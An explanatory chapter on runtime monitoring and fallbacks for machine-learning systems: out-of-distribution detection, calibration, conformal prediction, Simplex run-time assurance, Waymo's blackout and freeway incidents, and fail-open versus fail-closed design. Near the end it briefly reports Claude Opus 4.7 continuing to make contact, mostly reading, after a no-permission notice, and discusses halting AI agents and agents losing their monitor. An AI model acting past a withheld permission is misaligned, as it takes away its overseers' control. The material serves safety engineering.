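Engineers can also train several models for the same task, each from different random starting weights or on a different sample of the data, and raise an alarm when the models disagree. Running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one.

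A monitor can instead measure how far an input is from the training data. It usually does this with the activations z from one of the network's last layers. One common measure is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average over training examples of a class and Σ records how much the activations vary, separately and together. A deviation counts for less in a direction where the training examples vary a lot. If two activations vary independently, an input that is 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 4 on the other has a distance of 5. A cruder monitor notes the smallest and largest value of each activation in training and flags any input that falls outside this box.

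Finally, a monitor can check the output against written rules, such as Salay and colleagues' rule that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall. Such rules catch impossible outputs whatever their cause, but they miss wrong outputs that are plausible.

Probably none of these signals would stop the knee classifier's typical mistake, which is to label a healthy knee arthritic because of the hospital's tag. The classifier's confidence is high because the tag predicted the disease well in training. Other models trained on the same films would probably have learned the same shortcut and give the same answer. The film looks like thousands of others from that hospital, and a label of "arthritis" breaks no rule.

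### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors aims to detect inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. A monitor should detect the inputs on which the model is wrong. They define the scope of a model f as

D = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}

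A perfect monitor rejects everything outside this set and nothing inside it.

Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. As they brightened the photographs in three steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 percent. Yet the network still recognized one cat at the brightest setting, and it misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would reject the correctly classified cat and accept the misclassified frog. "Unusual" is also vague. After the first step of brightening, the network still gets four images in five right, and the definition doesn't specify whether a monitor should reject images brightened this much.

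Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by using their knowledge of which images they had added. They tested it on 27 datasets with two networks each. Some datasets added new kinds of object, some added blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and some added adversarial noise. With new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. In the other tests, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

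The 7 percent may understate the problem, because the share of missed errors depends on how many unusual inputs there are. Suppose a network makes 500 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If a test adds 10,000 images of unknown objects, all of which the network must get wrong, a perfect detector of unknown objects catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95 percent. If only 100 unknown objects appear, as might happen in ordinary use, it catches 100 of 600, or 17 percent.

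Real monitors also make mistakes. In the same tests, a simple version of the box monitor caught 75 percent of the errors on average, and 32 percent of its alarms were for correct answers. Guérin and colleagues improved it slightly by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified, which tend to be outliers and stretch the box. It then caught 77 percent of errors with almost no increase in false alarms. When they compared six monitors, a box monitor caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual inputs. A developer who chooses a monitor by its score on unusual inputs may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

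Later work has adopted their target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, however unusual the input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, repeats that detecting unusual inputs is at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

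This is the right way to score a monitor on labelled data, but in a safety case there is another reason to flag unusual inputs. Tests give little evidence about how a model will handle inputs unlike those tested. Even if the model gets such an input right, nobody could have justified relying on the model beforehand.

Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adds the model's internal representation of the situation to the things to monitor, alongside inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the model's activations lack the meaningful features that its predictions have been shown to rely on. Such a monitor could catch an input that looks normal and gets a confident answer. For the knee classifier, it would reject a film on which the network had detected a tag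 but no sign of disease. This works only if the engineer already knows to leave the tag off the list of acceptable features, so the monitor depends on a good explanation of the model.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, 90 percent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90 percent should be correct.

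Suppose the knee classifier reads 1,000 films and gets 100 wrong. For 850 films it gives its answer a probability of 99 percent, and 810 of these answers (95.3 percent) are right. For the other 150 it gives 70 percent, and 90 answers (60 percent) are right. The classifier is overconfident in both groups. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.85 × |0.953 − 0.99| + 0.15 × |0.60 − 0.70| ≈ 0.0465

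Engineers can often shrink the gap without retraining the model by dividing the log-odds of every answer by the same constant, which they choose using labelled films that the model has not trained on. Here, dividing by 1.5 lowers 99 percent to 95.5 and 70 percent to 63.8, which cuts the calibration error from 4.65 points to less than one.

This correction doesn't change which films the classifier is least sure about, and a calibrated model's probabilities can still be useless for finding errors. If the classifier gave every answer a probability of 90 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated on these films, but the 100 wrong answers would have the same probability as the right ones. Good calibration overall can also hide poor accuracy on one group. The classifier that was 95 percent accurate overall but 60 percent accurate on knees with implants would count as perfectly calibrated if it gave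 every answer a probability of 95 percent.

### Abstention

A model *abstains* when it declines to answer or passes the case to someone or something else. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the stated probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 80 percent, the knee classifier abstains on 150 of the 1,000 films, which include 60 of its 100 errors. That leaves 40 errors in 850 films, so the error rate on the films it answers falls from 10 percent to 4.7 percent.

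It was right about the other 90 films it passed on. If it had passed on 150 films at random, it would have caught about 15 errors, and the error rate on the rest would have stayed at 10 percent. The 4.7 percent error rate also excludes the 150 films, which still need a diagnosis.

Moving the threshold produces other combinations. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Plotting one against the other gives the *risk and coverage curve*. The first two rows below come from the example, and the others are invented to continue it:

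| Films answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 850 | 40 | 85% | 4.7% |
| 700 | 20 | 70% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 10 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 20% | 5.0% |

With a perfect ranking, the risk would reach zero at 90 percent coverage. The risk rises again in the last row because the ten remaining errors are tagged healthy knees, on which the classifier is most confident, so raising the threshold removes only correct answers. A developer who reports only one point on the curve could miss this rise. A low risk also means little without the coverage, since a model can reach almost any risk by answering only the easiest cases.

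### Conformal prediction

The threshold of 80 percent in the example was a guess. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee, and it works with any model, calibrated or not. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. For a 10 percent error target and 99 calibration films, the steps are:

1. Collect 99 films with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
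2. Give each film a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n films and an error target α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new film, score each possible diagnosis in the same way, and put every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

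Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The set then includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 percent. If the model gives arthritis 90 percent and healthy 10 percent, the set contains only arthritis. If it gives them 75 and 25 percent, the set contains both, which amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If the new film comes from the same source as the calibration films, it's just one more film in a group of 100, and the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no larger than the threshold, and the correct diagnosis is in the set. (Ties between scores can only raise this chance.)

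A stricter target requires more calibration data. A 1 percent target requires at least 99 calibration films. With fewer, the position given by the rule in step 3 is past the end of the list of scores, so every set has to include every diagnosis. The error rate of one in a billion that Pappas mentioned for safety-critical systems would require 999,999,999 calibration cases.

The guarantee is an average in several ways that matter for a safety case. It averages over the calibration films that the engineer might have drawn. Any particular 99 films give a threshold whose true coverage is typically about 3 points above or below 90 percent, while 999 films would bring this down to about 1 point. (Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the right diagnosis.)

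The 90 percent is also an average over patients. If 96 percent of knees have no implant and their sets are right 92 percent of the time, the average is still 90 percent even if the sets for knees with implants are right only 42 percent of the time. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but only if somebody has identified the group and labelled enough films from it.

The guarantee also averages over confident and doubtful cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prediction sets contain both possible diagnoses. These sets can't be wrong, so all 100 errors permitted by a 10 percent error rate may fall among the 600 sets with a single diagnosis. A doctor who acts on those 600 would then see an error rate of 16.7 percent.

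Distribution shift breaks the argument, because the new film no longer comes from the same source as the calibration films. Suppose nearly all tagged films in the calibration set show arthritis, and the model gives arthritis 95 percent whenever it finds a tag. A new clinic tags every film, and 70 percent of its patients have healthy knees. Every prediction set there contains only arthritis, which indicates the greatest possible certainty, but only about 30 percent of the sets are right. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration films that resemble the new ones. Reweighting would not help here, because the calibration set has almost no tagged healthy knees. The clinic would need to label some of its own films and recalibrate with them.

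### How often language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with one short answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers. The company then calculates

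guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

which it calls the hallucination rate. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models have not improved steadily. The rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. The rate can also change with the amount of reasoning.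 Carbon's 11 percent is for high effort, and the results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4 percent for medium effort.

A guessing rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of the answers are wrong, since it leaves out every question the model got right. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its figures are enough to work out roughly where four models sit on a risk and coverage curve, if one ignores partly right answers:

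| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 attempts a larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly than Opus 5.5 does, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it can answer more questions correctly. Argon answers only about half of the questions and is rarely wrong.

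Which model is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Fable 5.2 leads with 67, ahead of Carbon with 54. If a wrong answer cancelled five right ones, Argon would lead with about 38, followed by Carbon with 35 and Fable with 19, and Opus 5.5 would be below zero. When the company launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

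These rates are hard to apply to other uses. Each model's rate is based only on the questions it failed to answer correctly, so models are measured on different questions, and those that know more are probably measured on harder ones. A model with a search tool might look up what it would otherwise guess.

Relying on a model to flag questions it can't answer correctly also makes the learned component its own monitor. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names can switch off the model's refusal to answer, which is one way this self-assessment fails.

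### False alarms

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act through learned models, points out that the usefulness of calibration and of detecting unusual inputs depends on whether later parts of the system act on the uncertainty. People are more likely to act on an alarm if most alarms are real, and the share that are real depends heavily on how often the model is wrong.

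Take a monitor that catches 90 percent of errors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct answers. The table shows what it does to 100,000 cases:

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The monitor is the same in every row. With the most accurate model, a nurse would see about 55 false alarms for every real one, and would have good reason to stop checking them carefully. So improving a model can make its monitor less useful, and engineers should set the threshold again after each improvement.

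An engineer can set a monitor's threshold according to how many alarms people can handle. If radiologists have time to reread 15 films in every 100, the engineer sets the threshold to flag 15 percent and compares monitors by how many errors they catch at that rate. Missed errors produce no alarm, so to estimate how many there are, someone has to check a random sample of the cases the monitor let through. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 only shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate among all the cases let through is below about 1 percent.

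Machines that make many decisions a second need much lower false-alarm rates. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, there is a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring three flagged pictures in a row. Those alarms would be about a year apart if the mistakes were independent, but successive pictures are nearly identical, so the real gain is much smaller. Three pictures also take a tenth of a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 2 metres.

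Guérin and colleagues describe false alarms as a loss of *availability*, meaning the system is less often ready to do its job. Developers may weaken the safeguard to regain availability, as Uber did with the one-second braking delay in the Tempe car.

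## Falling back to a safer mode

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over in time. In Tempe, Uber's software recognized the emergency too late for the car to stop. A fallback, the simpler behaviour or component that takes over from the main one, therefore needs a rule for when to act as well as a plan for what to do.

### A capable controller and a simple one

A standard engineering pattern for this is the *Simplex architecture*, part of a family of methods called *run-time assurance*. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a capable but unverified controller that normally runs the machine, and a switch that can pass control to a simpler controller to keep the machine safe. In the traditional version, engineers prove in advance that the simple controller is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled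 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job. A learned controller may drive a car across a city, while the simple one only brakes, which is much easier to verify.

The switch has to act before anything has gone wrong. Call a state *safe* if no harm has happened yet. A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. A car doing 20 m/s towards a parked truck 10 metres away is still safe in this narrow sense, but it isn't recoverable. If R is the set of recoverable states, the switch lets the learned controller's command u through only if

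f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w in W

Here x is the current state, f gives the state one step later, and W contains every disturbance the engineers allow for, such as wind gusts up to some speed. If the condition fails, the simple controller takes over.

A system that starts in R therefore stays safe. The switch accepts only commands that keep the system in R. When a command might lead out of R, the system is still inside it, so the simple controller can take over in time. This holds however the learned controller works or was trained, even if its commands are nonsense, provided that the engineers have the right f, W and R, the switch has the correct x, and everything happens on time.

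R is often hard to compute, so Mehmood and colleagues replace the advance proof with checks while the system runs. The switch always holds a backup plan it has already checked. It accepts a new command only if a backup plan for the resulting state also passes the check, and otherwise it follows the plan it has. Because plans are checked before use, the backup controller can be a neural network too. In one of their case studies, the design provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though its networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

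In the original pattern, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to switch back to the learned controller and retrain it while the system is in use. Switching back too soon can make control jump back and forth between the two. Designers usually avoid this by requiring a larger margin for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it, for example by braking when the gap falls to 50 metres and handing back control only when it exceeds 70.

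A system can also stay safe but fail to finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of this work protects the vehicle without checking whether it can still finish its task, such as reaching its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

### How much a delay costs

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). It needs 0.8 seconds to detect a problem and switch to its fallback, which brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.8 = 16 metres before it starts to brake and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs about 49 metres to stop. For any speed v, an obstacle at distance d leaves the car recoverable only if

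d ≥ 0.8v + v²/12

Now suppose the obstacle appears 45 metres ahead. After the delay, the car has 29 metres left for braking, and it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 29) = √52 ≈ 7.2 m/s

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the car still has 52/400, or 13 percent, of its original energy. The fallback has made the collision much less severe but has not prevented it, so a safety case should count this only as a reduction in harm.

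The result is very sensitive to the delay:

| Delay before braking | Speed at 45 m | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops after 43 m | 0% |
| 0.8 s | 7.2 m/s | 13% |
| 1.0 s | 10 m/s | 25% |
| 1.8 s | 17.1 m/s | 73% |

The last row adds a one-second wait like Uber's, which leaves the fallback little time to do any good.

The assumption about the brakes matters too. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same 0.8-second delay leads to an impact at 13 m/s, with 42 percent of the car's initial kinetic energy. A proof based on the value of R for dry roads wouldn't apply there. On the dry road, a car going about 5 percent slower, at 18.9 m/s, would have stopped in time. Slowing down when conditions become doubtful is therefore a useful fallback, even before anyone knows whether there is a problem.

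### Changing a command as little as possible

A full switch to the simple controller can be a drastic response to a command that is only slightly unsafe. A *safety filter* instead replaces the command u with the nearest acceptable one, u′. It minimizes

‖u′ − u‖² subject to f(x, u′, w) ∈ R for every w in W

If u is already acceptable, the filter leaves it alone.

This example uses the same car with perfect brakes, no delay and a new decision every tenth of a second. The car is 36 metres from the obstacle when the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². The filter cuts this to just under 2 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop. But this puts the car at the edge of R, so a tenth of a second later the filter has to brake at the full 6 m/s². A filter that checks only one step ahead can therefore follow a gentle correction with an emergency stop. Engineers can avoid this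 by also limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink, but the filter then interferes earlier and more often.

Filters and switches can both fail when the system misjudges its own state, which is a particular concern when a learned component estimates that state. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) points out that existing safety filters assume the system knows its own state, or at least has an estimate of known accuracy. In many machines, that estimate comes from a neural network that processes camera images. If the network in a car misplaces an obstacle, the filter will steer the car away from the wrong place and may let it hit the obstacle.

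### Aircraft that taxi by camera

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, explains how the safeguards work. Three conventional monitors also estimate this position: one from GPS, one by detecting the painted line in the camera image, and one from acceleration measurements. The software selects the monitor with the highest current confidence and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

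The slow command shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when to resume after slowing or halting.

To test the safeguards, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the pattern can work but not how reliably.

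Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures nearly the same thing as the network does. This is harder for pedestrian detection, where engineers use a network because no conventional method works as well.

Sinha and colleagues address the harder case where nothing can replace the network's estimate. They define a *recovery set* as a set of states in which the system stays safe using only the measurements that remain reliable. For example, a drone that has landed in a field can't hit anything in mid-air, even if its vision fails. The planner must always keep open a route to a recovery set that the drone can follow without vision.

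Planning a fallback in advance changes how the system behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only once it had found a route to a landing area on the far side. Another version, which looked for a landing route only after losing its vision, came down on the road. The monitor in these simulations detected vision failures perfectly, so they test the planning but not the detection.

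The researchers tested detection on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction, and 900 more to test it. If the conditions in use match those of the calibration runs, the chance of staying safe for a whole run is at least

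1 − δ − 1/(n + 1)

where δ is a risk level that the engineer chooses and n is the number of calibration runs in which the network's error exceeded the permitted limit.

With the guarantee set at 90 percent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 percent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. However, 90 percent is far below what aviation requires. As with any use of conformal prediction, a stricter guarantee needs more calibration data, and here only runs in which the network failed can be used. The method also never returns control to the network once it has stopped the aircraft.

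*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a fallback that slows the aircraft whenever a second network predicts a failure, then lets the main controller resume when the images look safe again. If the warnings continue, the aircraft may stop completely. The fallback considerably reduced the number of starting positions from which the aircraft got into trouble. But the failure predictor did poorly on a runway whose yellow lines confused the main controller, because no runway in the predictor's training data had such lines. The extra checks also slowed the system from 33 decisions a second to 25.

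### Reduced modes for vehicles

A taxiing aircraft can slow down or halt. A road vehicle has more options, and designers can arrange them as a ladder:

| Mode | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Nearly everything | Faster traffic comes up from behind |
| Avoid some roads or conditions | Everything, on the remaining roads | The same problem turns up on a permitted road |
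| Pull over and park | Steering, brakes and enough vision to find a space | The car has to cross a lane while impaired |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Others run into the car or can't get past |

Slowing to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance of the car in the timing example from 49 metres to 16. Modes further down the table need less of the car to work, but they disrupt other people more. The best choice is usually the least disruptive mode that the car can still carry out reliably, which depends on what has failed. A car with a broken camera may be unable to pull over safely, even though parking would be better than stopping in the lane.

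The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. "Minimal" means lower than the alternatives available at the time, and the risk may still be high, as when a car stops on a railway crossing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about robots and concludes that no response is safe in every case. A robot that cuts its motors may fall if it is balancing, or drop a load it is holding.

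### Waymo's stalled cars

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many driverless vehicles fall back at once. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that several of the company's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

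The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from Waymo that it was safe to proceed. The rule mostly worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced a spike in these requests. In a statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo said that the spike created a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

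Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company can answer 20 requests a minute and normally gets 5. If an outage raises the rate of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because the car would wait only a few seconds.

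Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. In terms of the ladder, this moved the cars from a bad stopping place to a better one. Afterwards, the company began giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). This should reduce requests, but it relies more on the cars' own decisions. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

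The change addresses power failures, but other events could also make many cars send requests for help at once. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could put out traffic lights, block roads and cut phone connections at once, and streets full of stopped cars would be much more dangerous when ambulances and fire engines need to get through.

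### Keeping cars off the freeway

Eleven months later, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles forced a reduced mode on the same fleet by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department acted because three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and because of a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. In that incident, a car tried to get past a police traffic break, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

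The order covers only California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides everywhere while it reviewed the cars' performance. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. City rides and freeway testing with trained specialists continued, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

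The cars' own fallbacks evidently did not keep them out of the closures. A car falls back only if something on board detects the need, and nothing prompts a car to slow down or pull over if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Keeping the whole fleet off freeways works without such detection, even if no one knows why the cars made the mistake. But it also stops all the freeway trips that would have gone well, and it may move some trips to city streets, which have more pedestrians and cyclists.

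To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, which requires explaining why the cars failed. The DMV had already imposed one restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars entered construction zones again. Either the first correction addressed the wrong cause or it covered too few cases, so Waymo needs to test the next one on closures the cars have not yet encountered.

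### Default decisions in software

Software that sends messages or gives advice can fall back to a simpler way of making decisions. The simplest is a rule that its designers set in advance. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Oralytics, a clinical trial that encouraged people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt, based partly on data from an electric toothbrush. If the algorithm couldn't retrieve the data it needed, the software chose among the available options at random, with equal probability.

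A random choice is a sensible default here because neither option can do much harm. A fixed default also keeps the trial's records complete. Without one, staff might improvise a different response each time and not write it down, and nobody could later work out what the trial had tested. Choosing a drug dose at random would be indefensible, and a better default might be the patient's last approved dose or a call to a nurse.

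Two of the group's other projects show why default values should be logged and why a fallback should run on a separate machine. In HeartSteps, which encouraged physical activity, the software filled in estimated step counts when the real ones arrived late. It did not log the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers could not reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. In the pilot study of MiWaves, an app to help people reduce cannabis use, the algorithm and the software that delivered its messages ran on the same machine and competed for memory until both crashed. A fallback on that machine would probably have crashed too.

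### Losing a language model

Other systems lose one ability and keep the rest. In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) built a traffic-light controller that uses a language model to turn instructions about emergency vehicles into numerical priorities. A second, smaller network uses these priorities to determine which movements to favour. If the language model is unavailable, the software sets the priorities to zero and runs a reduced controller that takes only ordinary traffic into account.

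The researchers simulated a junction with and without the emergency objective, and compared both versions with conventional signals:

| Controller | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 23.5 s | 77.5 s |
| Emergency objective removed | 72.4 s | 75.1 s |
| Signals that respond to detected vehicles | 87.4 s | 99.6 s |
| Fixed timetable | 91.2 s | 108.2 s |

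Without the emergency objective, ordinary drivers wait slightly less, but an ambulance waits three times as long. The ambulance's wait is still shorter than with either kind of conventional signal, so the degradation is graceful compared with the signals many cities use now. If a report gave only the average wait for all vehicles, readers would not see that the fallback delays ambulances.

These figures don't come from a test in which the language model failed while an ambulance was waiting. Payra and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss from removing one objective, but note that it doesn't cover the complete fallback, which also removes information. The limit is loose. With their settings, it allows a loss of 40 percent of the highest possible score if each objective's reward can range from zero to the same maximum.

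The fallback also covers only the case where the language model is unavailable. If the model answers but confuses an ambulance from the east with one from the west, the controller will favour the wrong road, and no fallback will start unless something detects the mistake.

### Weaker models and halted jobs

Companies that offer language models can also answer with a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains. The user loses some quality but still gets a response, which is less disruptive than a refusal if the request was harmless.

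This resembles Simplex, except that the simple controller in Simplex is safe because engineers have proved something about it, whereas a weaker language model is safer only because it is less able to help with something dangerous. Switching to a weaker model is a reasonable way to limit misuse, but it doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes, which the weaker model will probably make more often. Users also need to know when the system has switched models, or they may trust an answer more than they should.

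The software equivalent of an emergency stop is to halt the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. As in the braking example, an agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions before it stops, in addition to any it takes before the problem is noticed. Halting is enough only if people can repair whatever the agent might do in the meantime.

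Stopping can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. A halt in the middle leaves the records split between the two databases, and neither is usable. The agent's designers can prevent this by having it keep all the originals until someone has checked the complete copy. A halt before then delays the move but leaves the original database intact.

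### Failing open and failing closed

Designers also have to decide what happens when the safeguard breaks. A system *fails open* if it carries on without the safeguard and *fails closed* if it blocks everything until the safeguard works again. Neither is always right. In a power cut, for example, an electric lock should open on a fire exit but stay locked on a bank vault.

For software that screens requests to a model, the choice depends on how common harmful requests are and what each kind of mistake costs. If a share q of requests is harmful, each causes damage H when it gets through, and blocking a harmless request costs B, then failing closed is better when

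q × H > (1 − q) × B

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, the damage is $1 million and a blocked request costs $10. The left side is then $100 and the right side just under $10, so the service should fail closed. If the damage were $1,000, the left side would be 10 cents and the service should fail open. But q may change during a breakdown. An attacker who knows that a system fails open has a reason to break the safeguard first, which would make harmful requests much more common while nothing is screening them.

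The harm from blocking can change too. A car that fails closed by waiting for confirmation at a dark junction delays its passengers by a few minutes if it is the only one waiting. In San Francisco, many cars waited at the same time and blocked streets for everyone else. A designer who sets B by looking at one car or one request will underestimate the harm when the whole system fails closed at once.

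A system can fail open for reversible actions and closed for irreversible ones. For example, an AI agent that has lost its monitor could keep drafting messages, which people can easily discard, but hold back payments, deletions and anything it would send outside the organization, since these may be impossible to undo.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days and payments are held for an hour before they leave the account, a slow safeguard has time to work. In the terms used for Simplex, these delays enlarge the set of recoverable states.

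People can easily misjudge which actions are reversible, though. Reading a file doesn't change it, but nobody can undo a leak of its contents. In Anthropic's reruns, nearly all the contact that Claude Opus 4.7 still made after the no-permission notice was reading, which a safeguard that blocked only changes would have allowed.

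## Backup models and human operators

No safeguard catches everything, so designers often add a second, such as another model that checks the first or a person who can step in. This helps only if the two fail at different times. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that common-cause failures, which are multiple failures with a shared cause, can undo the benefit of redundancy.

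### How shared failures add up

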